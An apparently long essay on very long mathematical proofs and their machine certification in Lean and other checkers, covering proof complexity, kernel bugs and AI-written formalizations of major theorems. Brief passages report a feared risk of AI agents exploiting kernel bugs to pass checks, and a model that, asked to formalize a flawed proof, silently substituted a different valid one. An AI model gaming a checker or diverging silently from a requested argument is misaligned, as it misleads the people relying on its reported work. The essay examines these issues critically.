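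Boolos thought that no standard first-order system can be a good model of how people recognise valid inferences, because they easily see that this one is valid. For a machine, the hard part is finding the right concept. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues gave the problem to automatic provers for higher-order logic, and none could solve it unaided. After the researchers supplied one or two definitions, much like that of *N*, several provers worked out the lemmas by themselves, and one version took a few milliseconds. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) still describes a person supplying the definition.

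### Friedman's trees

Boolos designed his inference to have a long proof. Friedman found an example in a theorem that mathematicians already cared about. The trees in it are finite branching diagrams that grow from a root, with one of six labels at each vertex. One tree fits inside another if we can match its vertices with vertices of the other in a way that preserves labels and branching points. Joseph Kruskal had proved in 1960 that in any infinite sequence of such trees, some tree fits inside a later one. Friedman (1998), in *length of proofs*, gives a finite version:

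There is a number *n* such that, in every sequence of *n* trees whose *i*th tree has at most *i* vertices, some tree fits inside a later one.

Even a weak system can prove this, because for the right *n* there are only finitely many sequences to check. But Friedman showed that in certain systems much stronger than Peano arithmetic, every proof has at least 2<sup>[1000]</sup> symbols, a tower of 1,000 twos. Allowing abbreviations would make little difference, perhaps shortening the tower to 998 twos. A stronger system has a short proof, which first establishes Kruskal's theorem for infinite sequences and then deduces the finite version. *Clarification of Smith Article* (Friedman, 2006), a later post, sketches an argument that trees with only three labels lead to far larger bounds.

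A modern checker could handle both the trees and Boolos's inference, because ZFC and Lean can both use the short proof in each case. The statement *S* would still be a problem, since *T* can be ZFC. A more natural example for ZFC would be a statement that has a short proof from axioms about very large infinite sets but no proof of feasible length without them. In 1998 Friedman was confident that such examples exist but had not worked one out.

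### Does every impossible puzzle have a short refutation?

Much simpler claims can also have unmanageably long proofs. If 100 people live in 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) estimates that deriving this in first-order logic, without treating numbers as objects, would probably take more than 100 million symbols. The proof takes a few lines if arithmetic is allowed.

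Computer scientists study such cases with logical formulas whose variables are either true or false. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes it true. Many practical questions have this form, such as whether a timetable can avoid every clash or whether a chip can reach a faulty state. If the formula is satisfiable, those values are a short certificate. If it is not, the obvious certificate lists every combination of values with the reason it fails, which takes 2<sup>300</sup> entries for 300 variables.

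NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers do. "Short" means that the length grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in the 1970s that NP equals coNP exactly when some efficient, sound checker has a short refutation for every unsatisfiable formula. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, then for every such checker, some correct answers of "unsatisfiable" have no short certificate for any person or AI system to find.

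Researchers have proved this for particular methods. Resolution, the method behind most practical solvers, repeatedly combines two conditions into a new one. For example, from "*a* or *x*" and "*b* or not *x*", it infers "*a* or *b*". In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially long refutations for formulas stating that *n* + 1 pigeons fit into *n* holes with no sharing, which is the same problem as the people and houses. In 1997 Pudlák proved a similar result, with different formulas, for a method that reasons with linear inequalities. Researchers have long tried and failed to prove such results for textbook systems of logic, which allow any formula as a step. In 1987 Buss found refutations of the pigeon formulas in those systems whose length grows only like a power of *n*, so a formula that needs very long refutations in one method can have much shorter ones in another.

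A short proof may also exist but be too hard to find. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, quoted by Buss, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of at most *n* symbols. If the time grew only like *n* or *n*<sup>2</sup>, Gödel wrote, a machine could replace mathematicians' reasoning about yes-or-no questions. Mathematicians could choose *n* so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further. Such a machine would also imply that P equals NP, so a computer could find short certificates about as easily as check them. The best lower bound in Buss's talk is only that the time must grow at least in proportion to *n*.

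### Checking a proof without reading all of it

A checker that uses random choices and tolerates a tiny chance of error can sometimes avoid reading a long proof by questioning a prover, in what is called an interactive proof. Suppose the prover claims that two networks have different structures, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its labels, shows the prover the result and asks which network it came from. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the structures differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

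In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that every problem solvable with a modest amount of memory has an interactive proof with a fast checker. Unsatisfiability is one of these problems. So even if NP and coNP differ, a prover could certify that a formula is unsatisfiable by answering the checker's questions, including when the formula has no short written refutation. In the known methods, however, the prover's work can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The exchange also convinces only the checker who chose the questions, because a transcript could be faked.

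Two provers can certify far more if they share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate. The theorem MIP* = RE, announced in 2020, implies that such a pair could convince a fast checker that a statement has a proof in ZFC, however long the shortest one is. The provers would need unlimited computing power, so this is possible only in principle. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes how AI agents, under human supervision, wrote a Lean proof of one of the theorems behind MIP* = RE.

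A probabilistically checkable proof is an ordinary formal proof rewritten so that a checker can test it at a few random places. The rewriting relies on the fact that two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is 1,000 and there are a billion points to choose from, a random point fails to reveal the difference at most once in a million tries. Encoding a proof in polynomials therefore spreads any error across almost the whole text. By a 1992 theorem, a checker can reject a false claim at least half the time by reading only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. Repeating the test makes a mistake as unlikely as one wants. The prover has to write out the whole encoded proof and must not be able to change it once checking begins.

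Succinct cryptographic arguments, which Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali developed in the early 1990s, remove the need to store the encoded proof where the checker can reach it. The prover computes a short fingerprint of the encoded proof, which commits the prover to that text. A second calculation on the fingerprint picks the places to reveal, so the checker doesn't have to request them. The certificate consists of the fingerprint and the revealed places, and can be a few kilobytes long even for an enormous proof. A false claim may also have a certificate that passes the check, but finding one should take more computing power than anybody has. This depends on cryptographic assumptions, which is why these are called arguments and not proofs.

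For a mathematical theorem, both of these methods need a complete formal proof, and the prover has to process all of it. They could save a reader from checking millions of lines of Lean, but they can't certify an informal argument. They also can't certify a first-order derivation of Boolos's conclusion, because the derivation is too long for any prover to store.

Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh applied succinct arguments to Lean in 2024 with a system called zkPi. It produced certificates for more than half of the theorems they tried from Lean's standard library and about one in seven from Mathlib, within a few minutes each. Someone whose computer could not compile a very large proof could still check the result with such a certificate, but someone with a much bigger machine would have to make the certificate first.

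Lean users already have a simpler way to shorten a check that consists mostly of calculation. They prove once that a checking program is correct, then compile and run it, so the kernel doesn't check the individual steps. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) uses this method to prove that multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices modulo 2 takes at least 23 multiplications. The compiled program ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than the kernel would have. But the proof then also depends on the compiler, and Mathlib does not accept such proofs. The paper demonstrates the risk with a toy checker compiled from an outdated definition, which led Lean to accept a proof of a contradiction. It also gives a second proof of the matrix result, in which the kernel evaluates every check.

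## What happens when a proof exists but is too long to check?

Mathematicians usually accept such a proof provisionally, sometimes for decades, until somebody writes a version that a machine can check. People or computers wrote out the proofs in this section, which are tiny compared with the theoretical bounds above. But each was still too long for the referees or their computers to certify.

### Proofs that referees could not finish

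In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours, and showed by hand that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then showed, for each arrangement, that a four-colouring of some smaller map could be turned into a four-colouring of any map containing the arrangement. Since every map smaller than the supposed counterexample can be coloured with four colours, the counterexample could be too, so no map needs five.

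The 1976 proof of the four color theorem took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, and its supporting diagrams filled some 400 pages of microfiche. In the 1990s four mathematicians set out to read the proof, gave up, and wrote a simpler one that still needed a computer. Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research announced a formal version of the simpler proof in 2005. He used Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq, to check the computer programs as well as the written argument.

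Referees could not fully check Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture, from 1611, is that no packing of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998 Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof with about 250 pages of argument and three gigabytes of programs and data. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for four years and reported that they were "99% certain" it was correct, but could not certify all the computer calculations. The 99% was an informal estimate of their confidence after they had checked many parts and found them sound.

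Hales responded by starting Flyspeck, a project to formalize the whole proof in two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. The project finished in August 2014 and confirmed the theorem. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the work at about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

Computers can check far longer proofs than this if the steps are simple. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek worked out whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with *a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup> = *c*<sup>2</sup>, such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825, which have more than 10<sup>2,300</sup> colourings. The researchers wrote the question as a logical formula, split it into about a million cases and ran a solver on 800 processors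 for two days.

The resulting refutation, known as the Boolean Pythagorean triples proof, takes up 200 terabytes. Each step adds a condition that follows from earlier ones by a mechanical rule. A checker can process the cases one at a time, so no computer has to hold the whole proof. Within a year, Luís Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had checked it with a program they had proved correct in Coq.

### Fermat's last theorem in eleven days

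Fermat's last theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts that two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed a year to repair it, with help from Richard Taylor. The version published in 1995 has 129 pages, which is short compared with the other proofs in this section.

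But those pages rely on many earlier results, and a formal version has to prove everything that Mathlib does not already contain. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London launched a community project to write the formal version. The project is funded until 2029, and its goal for that period is only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew by the late 1980s.

Anthropic's AI agents wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem between August 7 and August 17, 2026. Its 13 million lines contain 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

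The agents used a platform called Prove2Me, which checks each theorem's proof separately, assuming that the other theorems it relies on are true. This keeps each check small and lets many agents work at once. It also meant that when the platform marked Fermat's last theorem as proved, nobody had yet checked that the separate proofs fitted together. That night, one of the agents warned the project's readers that the result still needed an independent recheck.

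The team recompiled every theorem outside the platform the next morning, and a day later built them all as a single project. A separate tool then confirmed that the final theorem matched a reference statement relying only on Mathlib. The whole proof also passed Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine like the one Buzzard had to borrow. Maintaining such a long certificate also takes a lot of work. When the team moved it to a newer version of Lean, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files changed, and 5,672 needed individual repair.

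The certificate also covers less than its size might suggest. The agents proved several famous theorems only in the special cases needed to prove Fermat's last theorem. The project's documentation includes a warning not to cite these results as formalizations of the general theorems.

### A true theorem with a faulty proof

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, in which any two can be combined and each can be undone. Finite groups break down into simple groups much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups is the theorem that every such group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Its proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Leading group theorists declared it finished in the early 1980s, although one large part remained incomplete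 until 2004.

The company Axiom released a formal proof in October 2026. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the mistakes that came to light in the published articles were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions. A further 34 deviations from the published record were serious enough that the team had to resolve them. (Whether the formal statement defines all the groups correctly is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

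The most substantial of the 34 concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, gives the definitions it needs:

- An involution is a transformation, other than the one that changes nothing, that undoes itself when repeated.
- The centralizer of an involution *t* consists of the elements that commute with *t*, meaning that it makes no difference whether they come before or after *t*.
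- *O*(*G*) is the largest normal subgroup of *G* with an odd number of elements. A normal subgroup is a smaller group inside *G* that can be factored out, and a simple group has none except itself and the trivial one.

A group *G* is unbalanced if, for some involution *t* with centralizer *C*, *O*(*C*) is not contained in *O*(*G*).

For example, let *G* be the group of rearrangements of seven objects that take an even number of swaps. *G* is simple and has an even number of elements, so *O*(*G*) contains only the rearrangement that changes nothing. Let *t* swap object 1 with 2 and object 3 with 4. The three rotations of objects 5, 6 and 7, including the one that leaves them in place, commute with *t* and form a normal subgroup of its centralizer *C*. This subgroup has an odd number of elements, so *O*(*C*) contains it. *O*(*G*) does not, so *G* is unbalanced.

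The Unbalanced Group Theorem classifies the groups with this property, and the larger classification uses it to show that no simple group is missing from the list. The theorem's published proof, from 1986, relies on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples, but the theorem itself is true. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided the faulty step with an alternative argument, and Lean's kernel accepted the result.

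For 40 years, then, mathematicians had accepted a correct theorem on the basis of a faulty proof. A strict checker would have rightly rejected the 1986 proof, just as Lean rejected the bad proof that 3 is odd, but that would not have shown that the theorem was false. The experts judged the theorem more reliably than they checked its proof, perhaps because they had other reasons to believe it, such as decades of research that had turned up no missing group. Axiom could resolve all 34 deviations, which is also encouraging. But the classification is among the most closely studied theorems in mathematics, and I would not expect errors in less familiar work to be so harmless.

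### How long the certificates took

The table also includes the Feit–Thompson theorem, an early part of the classification. It implies that every finite simple group in which the order of combination matters has an even number of elements. The 1963 proof is 255 pages long. According to *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026), the first formal version was completed in 2012.

| Theorem | Size of the original proof | Proof claimed | Machine certificate | Lag |
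|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feit–Thompson theorem | 255 pages | 1963 | 2012, Coq | 49 years |
| Four-colour theorem | Over 1,000 hours of computing, 400 pages of microfiche | 1976 | 2005, Coq | 29 years |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 15,000 pages | Early 1980s, completed 2004 | October 2026, Lean | Over 40 years |
| Fermat's last theorem | 129 pages | 1993, repaired 1994 | August 2026, Lean | 33 years |
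| Kepler conjecture | About 250 pages, 3 gigabytes | 1998 | 2014, HOL Light and Isabelle | 16 years |
| Boolean Pythagorean triples | 200 terabytes | 2016 | Checker proved correct in Coq | Under a year |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean | November 20, 2026 | November 21, 2026, Lean | 1 day |

The lag depended little on a proof's size and more on whether the proof was already in a form that a checker could read. The 200-terabyte proof was certified in less than a year, while the 129-page proof took 33 years. Somebody had to translate the others, and for most of the period only people could do that. The 500,000 lines for the Kepler conjecture took 20 work-years, whereas AI agents wrote the 13 million lines for Fermat's last theorem in eleven days. The table includes only proofs that were eventually certified, so we can't use it to estimate the lag for a typical proof.

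### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis only as Lean code, so it needed no translation into a formal language. In the announcement, Alpöge mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages but thought it too unreadable to post. Mathematicians and Lean developers therefore had to establish that the code proved the Riemann hypothesis.

They began with the statement, which takes one line in Mathlib. The Riemann zeta function is a function of a complex number *s* that encodes how the primes are distributed. It equals 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that wherever else it equals 0, the real part of *s* is ½. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the check with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte, which ruled out an altered definition.

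By 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, every file had compiled on Sutherland's machine without errors. The axiom audit found only the standard three.

The Lean and Mathlib communities report that the two tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement using a separate "challenge" file. The file contained the statement without a proof and imported only Mathlib.

The last step was to run the proof through several kernels. Some of them read an exported copy that contained only the proof data, so malicious code hidden in the Lean source could not have interfered. The export unpacks to about 62 gigabytes, and Sutherland recommends roughly 100 gigabytes of memory for anyone repeating the full comparison. These were the results at 22:05 UTC that evening:

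| Checker | Running time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| con-leche, newest version | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | Accepted |
| nanoda | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | Accepted |
| Lean's kernel, file by file | Finished about 18:17 | Accepted |
| lean4lean, file by file | Finished about 21:55 | Accepted, after five files ran again with a higher step limit |
| Lean's kernel, on the export | Still running on a single thread | No verdict |
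| con-leche and con-ron, versions shipped with Lean | Stopped | No verdict: they did not support one type of definition |
| lean4lean, version shipped with Lean | Could not start | No verdict: it could not read files from the older Lean release |

The programs in the last three rows returned no verdict because of slowness, an unsupported feature and a version mismatch, not because of any problem with the mathematics. If they had been the only programs available, a correct proof of one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics would have gone uncertified.

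By the next day, Lean's kernel and con-ron had accepted the export too. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo repeated the compilation, the axiom audit, and the runs of Lean's kernel and nanoda, and found no errors.

### How much of the length was necessary?

Very little of the original proof's length was necessary in the case of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had predicted that others would soon simplify the argument massively. On November 25, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half of one percent of the original length. A version laid out for easier reading has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the short version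 the next day in a five-hour run.

Other long proofs by AI systems also contain a lot of padding. A formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning, according to Hales. In the Fermat proof, about a fifth of the lines are exact copies of material elsewhere in it, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The agents had proved each theorem in isolation, and copying a lemma was easier than sharing it. A proof's line count therefore depends on how it was produced as well as on how hard the theorem is, and it is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof.

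A proof that is too long to check today may become checkable if checkers improve or someone shortens the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, better checkers came first. Several kernels had already accepted the proof before Sernau and colleagues shortened it, so they could be confident from the start that there was a valid argument to shorten.

Length is still a barrier for machines, though. De Moura reports that Lean users have begun to propose libraries of more than a billion lines, about 60 times the length of Alpöge's proof. To help the independent kernels check libraries this large, Lean's developers plan a more compact file format and a way to recheck only the parts that have changed.

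### Why long proofs depend so heavily on the kernel

A mistake in a proof written for people often does limited damage. The proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for example, had a faulty step, but the theorem was still true and the rest of the classification could be repaired. A mistake in a proof checker's kernel can be much worse, because a kernel that accepts one contradiction can accept a proof of any statement. A reader would probably notice the problem in a two-page formal proof, but nobody would notice it in 17 million lines, so the kernel has to be correct.

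This worry gained some substance in July 2026, when two kernels accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture predicts that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it on July 25. Three days later, another user reported the underlying bug to Lean's developers, who had a fix ready within an hour. In his postmortem, de Moura attributed the bug to a programming mistake in the kernel and found no fault in Lean's logic. The other kernel was an old copy of nanoda, whose developer had fixed its bug a week before.

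The postmortem also bears on Paulson's objection, made on July 30, that no second checker had ever caught an error that the first let through. Two days later de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught every one. This answers the objection only in part, because the mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, not from proofs that anybody was relying on. Paulson also complained that stored proofs take up too much memory, and the 62-gigabyte export tends to support him. But that export also allowed programs by different developers to check the Riemann hypothesis within hours.

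Some people feared that AI agents would look for kernel bugs to avoid proving a theorem. Breitner, a Lean developer, had not seen an agent do this unless asked, but still wanted a checker with a proof of its own soundness. His first design, begun on July 30, justified every step in a simpler logic while it ran. It could handle a large part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow.

Its successor, con-leche, relies on a single proof that covers everything the program can accept. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a collection of sets in which all of it is true. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche cannot accept one. The proof does not slow the checker down. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, with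 about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The guarantee still depends on a few things that con-leche cannot certify. By Gödel's second theorem, it must rest on some assumption, such as the consistency of set theory. Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, so a kernel bug could in principle have let an invalid proof through. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two programs use different compilers, so compiler bugs could affect both only if both compilers had them.

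## What cannot be checked because the formal library is missing?

A proof assistant can check a theorem only after somebody has defined every concept in its statement and proved every earlier result that its proof uses. Mathlib supplies many of these definitions and proofs, but when one is missing, a correct result can go uncertified even if its own proof is short and the kernel works correctly.

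If only a background theorem is missing, a checker can still certify a result on the condition that the theorem is true. In May 2026 the company Logical Intelligence formalized a paper by ChatGPT whose counterexample answered a question of Paul Erdős. Buzzard (2026), in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, recounts that the Lean code proved only that the counterexample follows from a theorem in number theory. That theorem takes more than 100 pages to prove and draws on class field theory, which dates from the early twentieth century and which nobody had fully formalized. Mathematicians who accepted the theorem therefore had good reason to accept the counterexample. A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used the company's model Sol to formalize the theorem, which removed the condition.

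If a definition is missing, even a conditional certificate is impossible, because there is no formal statement to certify. Somebody has to write the definition, and Lean can't check whether it means what its author intended. Xena illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's last theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> ≠ *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. Lean compiles this statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. A reader who knows Lean can spot this mistake in two lines of code, but the same kind of mistake is much harder to find in thousands of lines of new definitions.

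The Hodge conjecture needs definitions on that scale. It concerns shapes given by polynomial equations, and predicts which of their topological features come from smaller shapes of the same kind. Its statement uses the cycle class map, which assigns a topological feature to each smaller shape, and Mathlib has no such map. The formal statement submitted to Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures written in Lean, relies on the 10,000 lines mentioned earlier. If an AI system proved that statement in Lean, mathematicians would have to read those lines to know whether it had proved the Hodge conjecture.

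The number of new definitions a result needs has little to do with how long its proof is:

| Result | Field | New definitions needed to state it | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to a question of Alexander Grothendieck | Algebra | None | 1,076 lines |
| Fermat's last theorem | Number theory | None | 13 million lines |
| Riemann hypothesis | Number theory | None | 17 million lines, later 76,000 |
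| Classification of finite simple groups | Group theory | About 5,600 lines | 43.1 million lines |
| Hodge conjecture | Algebraic geometry | Over 10,000 lines | No proof yet |

The first row shows how easy a check can be when the library already contains the necessary concepts. In July 2026 Sol found a counterexample to a question that Grothendieck had asked about 60 years earlier, and Anthropic's model Fable formalized it within four hours. Buzzard needed less than five minutes to confirm that the statement used only Mathlib's concepts, that it was the right statement, and that the proof compiled.

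### Definitions that nobody has checked

Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes its definitions from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. The file with the final statement imports more than 250,000 lines of that library, about 5,600 of which contain definitions that affect the theorem's meaning. They include the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, most of which are not yet in Mathlib.

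On November 12, 2026, Buzzard wrote on Xena that he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's sporadic groups. A day earlier, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, had reported that independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's formalizations. Both reports can be true, because an expert can be satisfied without having read every definition.

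Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. If Tau Ceti described the wrong group in place of a sporadic group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and could have no valid proof. This argument is good against mistakes that leave a group out but weaker against mistakes that add an extra one, because "every finite simple group is on this list" stays true when the list gets longer. Ruling out extra groups takes a proof of the converse, that every group on the list is simple. People can also test a definition by proving known facts from it, such as that the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements.

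### How much of OpenAI's release has a certificate?

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 is something like a natural experiment, because only some of its 722 papers came with Lean code. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the papers address 372 problems. Many problems have more than one paper. In theoretical computer science, for example, Fortnow lists 73 papers in 40 groups.

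Published figures for the share with Lean code vary, partly because they count different things. Xena counts any paper with at least some Lean code and gives about 45%, or roughly 325 papers. Leech and colleagues give 42% for complete Lean proofs, and Quanta Magazine gives about a third for results with formal proofs.

Lean code doesn't always certify a paper's main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, but in about 38 of these cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. The 45% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of papers whose main result had a certificate at release. OpenAI had not claimed more than this, and Buzzard's impression was that it published while some formalizations were still incomplete. The share may have risen since, as OpenAI promised more code.

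One of the 38 concerns Lech's conjecture, open since 1960. The multiplicity of a point on a shape is a whole number that measures how irregular the shape is there. It is 1 at an ordinary point of a curve and 2 where the curve crosses itself. The conjecture is that, for a well-behaved kind of map between shapes, a point's multiplicity is at least as large as the multiplicity of the point it maps to. OpenAI claims in its paper to prove this with no restrictions, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in its own right, but proving it in Lean doesn't certify the conjecture.

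A sign error led to the withdrawal of three papers, none of which had Lean code. It invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level.

The withdrawals are weak evidence that formalization kept errors out of the formalized papers. All three withdrawals trace back to a single error, and since more than half of the papers had no Lean code, a randomly placed error would probably have been in one of those. OpenAI also probably didn't choose at random which papers to formalize. One of the withdrawn papers dealt with a special case of the Hodge conjecture, an area where Mathlib lacks basic definitions. Errors may well go undetected longest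 in the fields that the library covers least, though one case can't establish that.

For the papers with code, someone still has to compare the formal statements with the written ones. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet done this. The work this takes depends heavily on the library. OpenAI's model proved in a 199-page paper that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a partial result since superseded by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so a mismatch would have been easy to see.

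### A certified theorem with an uncertified argument

Even a perfect match between the two statements certifies only the theorem, not the written proof.

Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the incorrect factorization (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>, which equals −1 at *x* = 0, whereas *p*(0) = 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean as code that compiles. The model instead used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

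They found subtler differences between the paper and the Lean code that OpenAI published on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI had announced a proof that smooth solutions of these equations can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper concerns an equation with a known function *F* and an unknown function φ. The lemma controls the first *m* derivatives of φ, given control of the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*. The closest result in the Lean code requires control of the first *m* + 5 derivatives of *F*.

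The difference comes from how the two proofs split *F* into waves of different frequencies and add up their contributions to φ. Solving the equation can multiply the contribution of a wave with frequency *k* by about *k*, while controlling each extra derivative of *F* divides it by about *k*. With four extra derivatives, the contributions shrink like 1/*k*<sup>3</sup>, fast enough for the sum to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a sum whose terms shrink like 1/*k*<sup>4</sup>, so it needs a fifth derivative. The paper's stronger estimate may well be true, but the Lean result does not certify it.

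Elsewhere, the paper bounds a term involving pressure by citing a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof instead uses an easier fact about the same operators and reaches a bound that depends on an additional quantity. A gap in the library could explain the different approach, although Bastounis and colleagues do not suggest this. A paper can cite a textbook theorem, but an AI system working in Lean must find the theorem in the library, prove it, or avoid it.

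Such differences are to be expected when the only test is whether Lean accepts the proof. If the written argument contains a mistake, the AI system has to depart from it to succeed. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't fully solve the problem, because somebody must then check the translation and compare it with the original.

The Navier–Stokes theorem therefore has a certificate, if its formal statement is faithful, but the paper's argument does not. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the argument is wrong. They recommend that mathematicians review the paper as carefully as any other. This seems right, since readers will want to reuse its lemmas and methods as well as its conclusion.

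Formalization is better at exposing false claims than faulty proofs of true ones. Buzzard had two AI models write an exposition of a topic in algebra and gave it to the company Logos to formalize. Logos's tool found an explicit counterexample to one of the claims, whose error Buzzard had missed when he read the text. The tool could not have silently fixed the proof, because a false claim has no proof. In the polynomial example the claim was true, so the model could replace the bad proof with a good one.

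### What the ambiguity theorem rules out

Bastounis and colleagues also proved a theorem about the limits of faithful translation. A hypothetical textbook numbers all polynomials in ten variables with whole-number coefficients. Its author picks one and defines *n* as the smallest natural number such that, when the first variable equals *n*, no natural numbers for the other nine make the polynomial equal 0. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)<sup>2</sup> = *r*<sup>2</sup> + 2*r* + 1.

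If *n* exists, the remark is trivial. But for some polynomials no number has the required property, so *r* is undefined and the remark refers to nothing. Lean may accept a translation anyway, because its function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Then *n* becomes 0, *r* becomes 1, and the equation holds. The theorem is that no program can decide, for every polynomial on the list, whether *n* exists, even with access to a solution of the halting problem. More complicated definitions of *n* make the question harder, without limit. Bastounis and colleagues therefore describe faithful autoformalization as harder than any computational problem.

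The theorem rules out a translator that gives the right verdict in every one of infinitely many cases. It does not show that any particular translation is unfaithful, or that an AI system can't translate a given paper correctly. For a single polynomial, someone may be able to prove whether an *n* with the required property exists. In a simpler example from the same paper, the polynomial *x* + *y* − *n* equals 0 when *x* = *n* and *y* = 0, so no value of *n* has that property. The theorem also doesn't rule out a translator that abstains when it can't tell.

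A translator can also formalize the remark without deciding whether *n* exists, by stating both that such an *n* exists and that the equation holds for the resulting *r*. Lean can compile this statement for any polynomial on the list, and the statement is false if *n* does not exist. Finding out whether it is true may still be impossible, but mathematicians face that difficulty even without a translation. The theorem matters mainly for translators that must also supply a proof whenever one exists.

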